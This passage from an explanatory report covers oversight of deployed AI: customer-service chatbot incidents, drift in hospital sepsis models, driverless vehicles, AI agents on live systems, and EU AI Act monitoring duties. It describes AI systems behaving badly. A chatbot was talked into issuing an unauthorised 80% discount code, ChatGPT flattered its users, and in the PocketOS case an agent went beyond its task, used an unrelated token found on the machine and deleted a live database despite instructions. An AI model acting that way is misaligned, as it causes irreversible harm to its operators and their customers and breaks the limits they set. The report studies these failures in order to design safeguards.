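An assistant may also promise something the company never meant to offer. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a small British business whose chatbot had no authority to give discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to create a discount and raise it to 80%, and the chatbot produced a discount code. The ordering system did not accept the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than £8,000 and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. The account comes from a single anonymous Reddit post from February 2026, so it is more an illustration than evidence.

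Hinojosa argues that businesses should have to honour such promises under the doctrine of apparent authority, which binds a business to what its agent agrees if the business has led a reasonable customer to believe that the agent may agree to it. The argument is persuasive when a customer asks a plain question and gets a plain answer, but weaker when someone spends an hour pressing the software until it agrees, because that person has good reason to doubt that the offer is genuine. The Hamm court expressly left open whether a company is responsible for replies that a user provokes with slanted questions.

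In the British case, a person saw the order before the goods left and could tell from it that there was an error. When refunds and claims are fully automated, wrongful payments are easier to discover than wrongful refusals. A wrongful payment shows up in the accounts, where someone has a reason to look for it, while a wrongful refusal looks like a saving. If a company finds that its software pays out too often and tightens the rules, wrongful refusals may rise while its figures improve. To find them, someone has to review a sample of refused cases as well as paid ones.

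Errors in bookings can stay hidden until the customer travels. Suppose a hotel group's voice agent enters the wrong date for 10 guests a day, and every guest arrives 60 days after booking. The group will have made 600 wrong bookings before the first guest arrives to find no room. A written confirmation lets guests catch the error sooner if they read it. Without one, phone customers have no evidence like Moffatt's screenshot unless the company keeps a recording.

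### Stolen accounts and leaked data

The largest customer-service incident of 2026 involved an AI support assistant that Meta introduced in March for all Facebook and Instagram accounts. Besides answering questions, the assistant could help people get back into accounts they were locked out of. According to All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password. Here's What to Do*, attackers exploited a flaw in account recovery between 17 April and 31 May to reset passwords on 20,225 Instagram accounts. Roth, in *Hackers likely hijacked over 20,000 Instagram accounts with Meta's AI chatbot*, reports that Meta confirmed the number in a notice to the state of Maine and blamed a bug. The assistant had failed to verify that the person asking owned the account.

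Meta discovered the problem on 31 May, 44 days after it began, and disabled the tool. By then outsiders had noticed too. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that attackers defaced the Obama White House's Instagram account that weekend, and that instructions for the attack began to spread on Telegram. All About Cookies reports that the method had circulated in hacker forums for weeks. If so, someone who followed those forums could have warned Meta earlier.

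On average, attackers reset about 460 accounts a day. At that rate, stopping them on day 5 would have limited the total to about 2,300, although the attacks may have been concentrated towards the end. A good security test before launch could have found the missing identity check, so the case supports time-limited work as well as continuous oversight. Once the test had missed it, only monitoring could have shortened the six weeks. The repair also needed checking. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that attackers were still taking over accounts a day after Meta declared the problem solved.

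Personal data can also leak from a supplier. In October 2026 researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found that the AI supplier 302.ai had left 17.6 million files in openly accessible storage. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that the files included more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, some of them from customer support. The researchers did not confirm any malicious access. A deployer can't detect this kind of leak by monitoring its assistant's replies, so it has to rely on limiting what the supplier stores and on a contract that requires the supplier to report leaks.

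### Customers in distress

Harmful advice to vulnerable people is probably the failure least likely to show up in complaints. People often contact a company because something has gone wrong in their lives, as Moffatt did on the day of a death. They may be ill, in debt or frightened, and so less likely to question a bad answer or report it afterwards. The company may hear about it later from a relative or a lawyer.

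OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the rate among a company's customers were only a tenth of that, an assistant with 100,000 weekly users would still have seven such users each week. An assistant that flatters its users, as ChatGPT briefly did in April 2025, could do them real harm.

An ordinary factual error can also cause harm. The Hamm court pointed out that botched cosmetic procedures have far-reaching consequences, and that people choose a doctor partly by specialist title. A wrong answer about a doctor's title could therefore influence who operates on them. For subjects like these, the company should decide in advance which conversations the assistant must pass to trained staff immediately, and someone should read those conversations regularly.

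### Customers who cannot reach a person

Passing a customer to a person works only if one is available. On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok stopped responding, Claude for nearly three hours and ChatGPT for just over two, according to ITWeb's *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026). The article is a press release from Backspace, which sells business phone services and so has an interest in the subject, but its question about who picks up the phone is fair. If the insurer with 5,000 conversations a day had relied on Claude and its customers had written at an even rate, about 600 conversations would have gone unanswered. A company needs a fallback, meaning another way to do the work while the AI system is off, even if it is only a form that promises a call the next day.

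An assistant that works but keeps customers from reaching staff is harder to notice than an outage. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) observes that a customer who disappears looks like a success, because the company records a conversation that ended without using any staff time. Some of these customers complain elsewhere. For example, *Verizon Replacing Its Customer Service Personnel With AI* (Sohail, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Verizon's customers objected in public to poor AI replies in its live chat. Such complaints are a reason to count how many people had the problem, since the complaints alone can't establish that.

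From 1 January 2027, California will let customers of companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million ask for a human agent, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). The company must provide one within 15 minutes or schedule a call within one business day. It must also disclose that its chatbot is artificial, which would rule out an undisclosed "Sam". Penalties reach $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one. If every missed request counted separately, 100 of them could cost $995,000. To know whether it complies, a company has to time every request for as long as the chatbot runs, including at night and on busy days.

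### What a resolution rate measures

These incidents don't show how often customer-service assistants go wrong, because nobody counted the conversations that went well. Outsiders noticed most of them first, but that share is inflated because faults that a company finds and fixes itself seldom become news.

The figure a buyer is most likely to see is the supplier's own resolution rate, which is often the share of conversations that end without a handover to staff. This rate can be quite different from the share of problems solved. The following numbers are invented.

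| How the conversation ended | Per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|
| The assistant solved the problem | 560 |
| The customer gave up | 90 |
| The customer left with a wrong answer and did not know it | 50 |
| The assistant passed the customer to staff | 300 |

The resolution rate is 70% if every conversation not handed over to staff counts as resolved, but the assistant solved only 56% of the problems. If the company then hides the button for reaching staff and 100 more customers give up, the rate rises to 80%, although the assistant has solved no more problems. Satisfaction scores don't fully correct this, because the 50 customers who got a wrong answer may be happy when they fill in the survey.

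*How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a European study in which consumers who saw incorrect advice from an AI shopping assistant felt much more strongly that the service had failed to meet their expectations. The results suggest that loss of trust may determine whether people keep using the tool. The study helps to estimate the effect of errors that customers notice, but it cannot give an error rate for assistants in use because the researchers chose which answers were wrong.

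A buyer should therefore ask a supplier how it defines a resolved conversation, which conversations it left out, and whether it checked if customers came back with the same problem. The company can get a more reliable measurement by having someone who knows its current policies judge each answer in a random sample of conversations. To compare the assistant with staff, it can send similar customers to one or the other at random and count how many make contact again within a fortnight. If the assistant got only the easy questions, it would look better than it is. These results also go out of date, for the same reasons as those of a launch test.

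### Uses that can do without continuous oversight

Not everything that customers see needs this much attention, as four common uses illustrate.

| Use | Why a project or occasional review is enough | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Search box that returns links to fixed pages | Customers read the company's own approved text | It starts to write summaries of the pages |
| Drafts of replies that staff edit and send | An employee checks each answer against the customer's record | Staff no longer have time to read the drafts |
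| Menu of buttons with prepared answers | The company can test every path | The company adds a box for free questions |
| Sorting incoming emails by department | Staff see a misplaced email and pass it on | The software also closes or rejects requests |

Adding AI-written summaries to the search box on a company's own site is a small change, but it means the company now publishes new text that nobody has read, where before it only pointed to approved text. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled that the overviews a search engine generates with AI are the operator's own content, not merely search results (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned a public search engine, but the change on a company's site is similar.

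How well employees can check AI-drafted replies depends partly on their workload. An employee who has to send 60 replies an hour has one minute for each draft, including the time needed to open the customer's record. An organisation can easily test whether employees catch errors by putting a few deliberately wrong drafts into the queue, stopping them before they reach customers, and counting how many the employees would have sent.

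## Hospitals, driverless vehicles and agents with access to live systems

Most customer-service failures lose a company money or trust, and it can usually repair part of the damage. An AI failure in a hospital or a driverless vehicle can kill someone. AI agents, which use tools to take actions such as editing files or issuing refunds, can destroy a company's records if they have access to the live systems it runs on.

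How much harm continuous monitoring can prevent in these settings depends on how fast the harm grows, who would notice it, and whether the system has a safe state, in which it can wait without doing further harm. If harm builds up evenly over a period *H*, and people need a time *R* to detect the fault and contain it, monitoring can prevent at most a share 1 − *R*/*H* of the harm, and none if *R* is longer than *H*. For example, if a faulty hospital model would do steady harm for a year and staff stop it after a month, they prevent eleven-twelfths of the harm. If an agent deletes a database in nine seconds and its owner takes ten minutes to react, the deletion is complete before the owner can intervene.

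| | Hospital prediction model | Driverless vehicle | Agent with access to live systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast harm grows | Over months as accuracy declines, but within hours for one patient | Within seconds in a crash, over weeks if a fault recurs across a fleet | Often within seconds |
| Who would notice | Possibly nobody, unless someone compares predictions with outcomes | Passengers, remote staff, police, other road users | The owner, once something stops working |
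| Safe state | Staff assess patients without the model | The vehicle is parked out of traffic | The agent can read but not change anything |

### Hospital models at new sites

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that predicts it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, but a widely cited external study in 2021 found it much weaker than Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies with a combined 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own studies at three sites. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen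 patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, using the scores it produced during live operation. Each health system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. To compare the four systems, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each.

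| Health system | Visits | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 54,420 | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the original at every site. On the same patients, the original had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Epic's estimate for the new version, an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, was also much closer to the measured results than its estimate for the original.

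But a hospital couldn't safely copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, possibly far fewer. Even at the right threshold, most alarms are false. Of every 1,000 visits at Michigan that the study could assess, about 41 involved sepsis. The model flagged about 25 of those, missed 16, and also flagged about 163 patients who did not develop sepsis.

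The same model can also look better or worse depending on whether a hospital evaluates whole stays or individual scores. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for three days receives almost 300. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found that the new version had an AUROC of 0.86 for whole stays but 0.62 for individual scores. When each score was judged separately, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. The whole-stay figure is useful for comparing models, but a nurse's experience during a shift is closer to the figure for individual scores. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts, perhaps for eight hours after each one.

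As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues cite, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. A hospital that has never measured the original model's performance on its own patients may not know it has a reason to switch.

### Loss of accuracy after launch

Detecting drift requires following a model over time in one place, not comparing hospitals. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds during the study. None consistently maintained the performance it had shown in tests before launch.

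Calibration also worsened, often before the AUROC did. A model is well calibrated if, among patients it gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have the event. A model can rank patients correctly and still get all the percentages wrong, which matters when staff act at a fixed threshold or add the predictions up. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 to predict who would need a bed, then ran it unchanged on six later years of data. The average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, with most of the increase between 2020 and 2022. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed this, because the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875.

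Even a change in record-keeping can cause drift. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. The researchers ran it silently for 13 months, meaning that nobody acted on its predictions. Over 5,882 appointments it reached an AUROC of 0.61, down from 0.65 in validation. Its most useful input was the recorded reason for the appointment. Between 2015 and 2019, staff entered no reason for about 13% to 15% of appointments, but this later fell to 5% or 6% as record-keeping improved, so a blank field no longer meant the same thing.

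The MRI model's decline was fairly small, and some models hold up well. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a study of a model that predicts deaths after surgery, reports a statistically significant but modest decline. The original model's data included outpatients as well as inpatients. The studies cover few models, and Kopanitsa's four all come from one organisation. The studies give hospitals good reason to check accuracy and calibration every month or quarter, but they don't show that clinical models generally get much worse after launch.

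A sudden fault is more urgent than gradual drift. If the link to the laboratory system breaks at night, a sepsis model may stop issuing warnings. At Emory, half of the correct warnings came less than 1.9 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, so a two-hour outage would eliminate the advance notice for many patients. A broken link is much easier to detect than a loss of accuracy. Kopanitsa found that missing inputs and late data gave early signs of trouble, while records of patients' outcomes arrived too late to do so. Software can check every few minutes whether laboratory results are still arriving, without anyone knowing which patients have sepsis.

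When a sepsis model fails, the safe response is to switch it off and have nurses and doctors screen patients themselves. This works only if staff know the model is off and still have the time and habit to screen. A silent failure is more dangerous than an announced one because staff may take the absence of an alarm as a sign that a patient is fine.

### How many hospitals check their models

The most recent national figures on local checks in the United States come from a 2024 survey. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 1,587 hospitals that use predictive AI, meaning models that classify patients or give them a risk score.

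| Check | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

These checks are becoming more common. A year earlier, 63% of hospitals checked all or most models for accuracy and 44% checked for bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, a peer-reviewed analysis, reports almost the same percentages for both years.

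Even so, the share of hospitals that continuously monitor most of their models is probably below 58%. The question covered "evaluation or monitoring" after launch, so a hospital that checked each model once could truthfully say yes. Another 18% did not know whether anyone did this, which is worrying because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's health IT. About half of the hospitals surveyed replied. The researchers weighted the results to correct for this, but hospitals with good monitoring may still have been more willing to respond.

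In Chang and colleagues' data, 74% of hospitals held more than one group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four groups. Several groups can bring different expertise, but a hospital still needs one person responsible for responding when a sepsis model fails at 3 a.m.

Hospitals have also adopted a great deal of AI since giving those answers. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 77% used generative AI, up from 32% a year earlier, mostly to write notes from recordings of consultations. They did not measure local checks. The 2024 figures describe how hospitals checked risk scores, and hospitals may not check AI-written notes equally often.

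### When a correct warning makes a model look wrong

Clinical models are hard to check against patient outcomes because doctors act on the warnings and change those outcomes. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients and gives each a 30% risk of dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Without treatment, 300 of them would develop it. Doctors respond to the warnings and prevent half of these cases, so only 150 patients develop it. Comparing the predictions with the outcomes will make the model appear to overstate the risk by a factor of two, although 30% was the correct risk without treatment.

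*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar case, in which doctors respond to a warning of septic shock by giving fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure never falls. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) points out that the distortion grows as a model becomes more successful. If the doctors in the example prevented 90% of cases, only 30 would remain, and the model would seem to overstate the risk tenfold. Retraining the model on these results could make it dangerous, because it would learn that the patients its warnings had kept safe rarely get worse, and it might stop flagging them.

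A model can also appear accurate while harming patients. Suppose it predicts that certain patients will die even with intensive treatment, so doctors withhold the treatment and the patients die. The prediction looks correct, although some of those patients might have lived if treated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) sets out when this can occur, and concludes that a fall in measured accuracy after launch may mean the model is helping. An alarm that goes off whenever accuracy falls could lead a hospital to switch off a model that saves lives.

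The cleanest solution is to withhold the model's output for some randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* raises the ethical objection that these patients may be worse off once staff rely on the model. A precise answer would also require many patients. Wong and colleagues recorded 1,345 sepsis cases at Michigan in four months. Withholding the output for 5% of patients would leave about 67 of those cases to measure. If the model caught 60% of them, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, so the hospital could not distinguish a model that catches half of all cases from one that catches 70%. About 40 patients with sepsis would also miss a warning that the model could have given.

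For a new model, a silent trial like the one for MRI appointments avoids much of this difficulty, because staff do not yet rely on the model's predictions. Once a model is live, a hospital can record what staff did after each warning and compare similar patients who did and did not receive treatment. That comparison can mislead, because sicker patients tend to get more treatment. The hospital can also track sepsis deaths, but these may change for unrelated reasons, such as a new antibiotic policy. None of these measurements is conclusive, so someone with clinical knowledge has to interpret them.

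### Remote support for driverless vehicles

A vehicle at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second. If a remote employee needed two seconds to see a hazard and react, the vehicle would travel about 28 metres before they responded, even with no delay in the video link. Remote staff therefore can't prevent most crashes, and the vehicle has to brake or steer by itself.

A driverless taxi service needs staff on duty whenever it operates, even if that is all night. At Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, remote staff help vehicles in confusing situations, for example by indicating which lane is open at a building site, while the vehicle continues to do the driving. Staff are also needed to speak to passengers, help the police, and send a crew to a vehicle that can't move.

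A safe state is harder to reach for a driverless vehicle than in a hospital. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but it was wrong here because the pedestrian was under the vehicle.

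Stopping can also cause trouble. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo vehicles blocked junctions while they waited for help. Waymo said its vehicles can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that so many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles each ask for help once an hour and each request takes a minute. On average about 17 employees are busy, so a team of 25 can cope. If a power cut makes each vehicle ask ten times an hour, the requests would occupy about 167 people, and the team of 25 could answer only 1,500 of the 10,000. In practice a waiting vehicle would stop sending new requests, but it might be standing in a junction. Staffing for an average hour is therefore not enough when one event can affect every vehicle in a city. The company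 also needs a way to reduce requests or take vehicles off the road early.

### Waymo's school bus recall

Monitoring is much more useful when a fault recurs across a fleet, because it can prevent later cases. Much of this monitoring relies on records from outside the company, including the crash reports that operators must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

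In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo taxi driving around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Drivers must stop for a bus showing these signals because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, then reported that Waymo vehicles had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the school year began in August, or more than once a week. A monitoring system that counted only collisions would have missed these cases.

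Waymo fixed the fault with a software update, which it had installed remotely across the fleet by 17 November. In December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, which put the fault and the fix on the public record. No one had reported an injury.

Austin's school district said that some violations had happened after Waymo told it about a software fix, and it continued to report them after the recall. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, opened its own investigation.

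Remote updates let a company repair thousands of vehicles in days, much faster than a mechanical recall, but they can spread a new fault just as quickly. A repair that works in simulation may also fail on the street. After its update, Waymo needed evidence from real encounters with school buses, but it did not own the cameras on the buses. A company should agree in advance with schools, police and bus operators on how they can report a problem and how quickly it will respond.

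### The nine-second deletion at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. The company's founder published an account about a day later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). Railway, the infrastructure supplier that hosted the database, published its own soon afterwards (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The two accounts agree on most of the facts.

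The agent was the programming assistant Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. When some login details did not match, it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for a way to delete the volume and found an access token, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file. It used the token to send one command to Railway's API that deleted the live data, which according to Crane took nine seconds.

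PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave access to the whole account, including the power to delete live data. Crane wrote that Railway had offered no narrower option and no warning. Abdelwahab replied that tokens with less access did exist, but conceded that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Either way, PocketOS did not know the token could delete live data, and had left it where the agent could find it.

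Several other protections also failed. The agent had been given written instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked. Afterwards it wrote that it had broken them and had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause, but the deletion shows that the instructions did not prevent it. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Railway also kept the ordinary backups in the volume they were meant to protect, so the backups seemed to be lost too.

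Crane noticed the deletion and publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the most recent backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest.

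Abdelwahab reports that Railway eventually recovered all the data, and explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another location. Many press reports wrongly describe a permanent loss because they repeated Crane's first account, which he wrote before the recovery. PocketOS and its customers had a weekend of disruption, but the harm could have been far worse if Railway had not kept a copy that the agent could not reach.

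Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a notice dated 1 May, announced that deletions through the API could now be undone for 48 hours as well. This makes monitoring useful again, because a person has two days to notice a mistake before it becomes permanent. But if an agent deletes a little-used archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion becomes permanent at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returns to work.

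### The deleted season of a Swedish television series

In October 2026 an AI agent was blamed for another large deletion, this time probably wrongly. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige* from a server that the production company, Mastiff, had given it access to. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), a Swedish summary of that story, attributes the claim to unnamed sources and puts the loss at many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it did not know of any AI involvement. The premiere moved to 2027 from 22 November, the date given in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026).

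*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the series by mistake, with no AI involved, and that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the series again. TV4 is not neutral, but its investigation is better evidence than unnamed sources, and the case should not be counted as an AI incident.

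It is still useful for deciding how to protect live systems. A working backup would have saved the season whether a person or an agent had deleted it. The confusion about the cause also shows the value of giving each agent its own account. If an agent uses an employee's login, the server records the agent's actions under the employee's name, and an investigator may be unable to tell which of them deleted a file.

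### Controls that work before the harm

When an action takes seconds and nobody can reverse it, the organisation has to prevent it or make it reversible in advance. The main ways to do this are to limit permissions, require approval for irreversible actions and keep separate backups.

Limits on an agent's access should cover everything it can find, which may be much more than its owner deliberately gave it. PocketOS's agent needed no access to live data for its task, but it could search a computer that held a key to that data. It is safer to run the agent in an isolated environment that contains only the files for the task, with a token that expires after a few hours and works only on the test system. The agent may still make the same bad decision, but the supplier's software will reject the command. An agent with little access can do less, and developers have to set up the environment for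 each kind of task, but these drawbacks are easy to justify when a task could destroy a company's records.

Approval works best when people have to give it rarely. If an agent takes 300 actions a day and a careful check takes 20 seconds, checking them all would take 100 minutes, and most people would start approving without reading after the first fifty harmless requests. If only three of the actions are irreversible, checking those takes a minute. The software that carries out a deletion should enforce the approval, because the agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt. Crane argues for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent to a person's phone. The person also needs to see what the command will affect, for example "Delete the live customer database?" rather than "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?", which is almost impossible to judge.

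A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete it, so it should be kept in a different account, preferably with a different supplier. The age of the latest usable copy determines how much an organisation can lose. With a separate copy from the previous night, PocketOS would have lost less than a day of bookings even if Railway had recovered nothing.

Some actions can't be undone. Nobody can recall an email that customers have already read, and a payment to a fraudster may be gone within minutes. Holding an agent's payments for 30 minutes before they leave the account gives software and staff time to stop a suspicious one. Limiting the total also helps, since an agent that can refund at most $500 an hour can lose no more than $8,000 between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m. The limit has to apply to all copies of the agent together, because ten copies with separate limits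 could lose $80,000.

An organisation can set up all of these controls in a one-off project, and that may be enough for an agent that works only on test data. If an agent can change live systems, the controls need continuous oversight because they can fail without any visible sign. For example, employees may create new tokens, a developer may give an agent wider access to finish an urgent job, or a backup may stop running after a software update. Someone should regularly list every credential the agent could reach, try a forbidden action on a harmless test file, and restore a backup to check that it works. If nightly backups stop working on 1 March and nobody tries to restore one until an agent deletes the database on 1 June, the company loses three months of data despite having a backup policy.

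## Legal duties that continue after launch

Laws or regulators require some organisations to keep monitoring an AI system after launch, to report its failures within a set time, or both. Some less familiar duties already apply, but several of the best-known ones are not yet in force.

### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, sets its heaviest continuing duties for high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and safety components in transport networks or surgical robots.

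Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a post-market monitoring system. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as all the activities by which a provider collects and reviews experience from the system's use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Collecting data without reviewing it would not meet this definition. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. The Commission originally had the power to impose a standard plan, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, removed that power so that providers could fit monitoring to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

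Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. Vague instructions leave this duty unclear, so a buyer should ask what the provider expects it to check. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial law.

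A deployer can become a provider without building anything if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a company that buys a general chat assistant for its staff and then uses it to rank job applicants could take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 72.

### Reporting serious incidents

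Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, in the country where the incident occurred. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
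- serious harm to property or the environment

A recruitment tool that unlawfully rejects women could therefore cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets three time limits, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement (broadly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states) or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
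| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or probably did, without waiting for the deadline. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

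The reporting period starts when a provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that never looked for incidents might never have to report one. The monitoring duty in Article 72 makes it much harder to avoid reporting this way.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, the reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the deployer instead. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, notes that the Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. Suppose a fire service establishes at 6 p.m. on Friday that a caller died because its software ranked the emergency call too low. If the person who handles such reports returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours will have passed, which is longer than the 24 hours in the draft guidance.

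To limit double reporting, Article 73 of the Act requires providers of medical devices, and providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. They report other incidents through the existing channels.

The Act required the European Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not open a consultation on a draft until 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that the final version had still not appeared by late July 2026. The final version could therefore change the 24-hour reading.

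### The bar on altering the system

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But under Article 73, it must tell the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and may affect later study of the causes. Taylor Wessing describes the draft guidance more broadly, as barring any such alteration until the authorities know, not only those made during an investigation.

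This conflicts with how many engineers work. When a system misbehaves, the quickest fix may be to rewrite its instructions, retrain the model or delete corrupted data, any of which can destroy evidence of what went wrong.

The rule doesn't oblige anyone to leave a dangerous system running, and Article 26 requires deployers to suspend a system that presents a risk. Switching it off usually leaves the evidence intact. A rollback should also comply if the team keeps the faulty version, its settings and its logs. If the only repair would overwrite the faulty version, the provider should contact the authority first.

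Evidence is harder to keep when a supplier owns the model, because the supplier may change or retire it during the investigation. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs in order to comply. The provider can use that agreement to require the supplier to keep any version involved in an incident.

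### When the high-risk duties begin

The amended Article 113 delays the main rules for high-risk systems to two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts

Strictly, the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the deployer's duties in Article 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, and the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still applies to anything Article 113 does not delay. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats monitoring and incident reporting as in force since August for products under Section A of Annex I.

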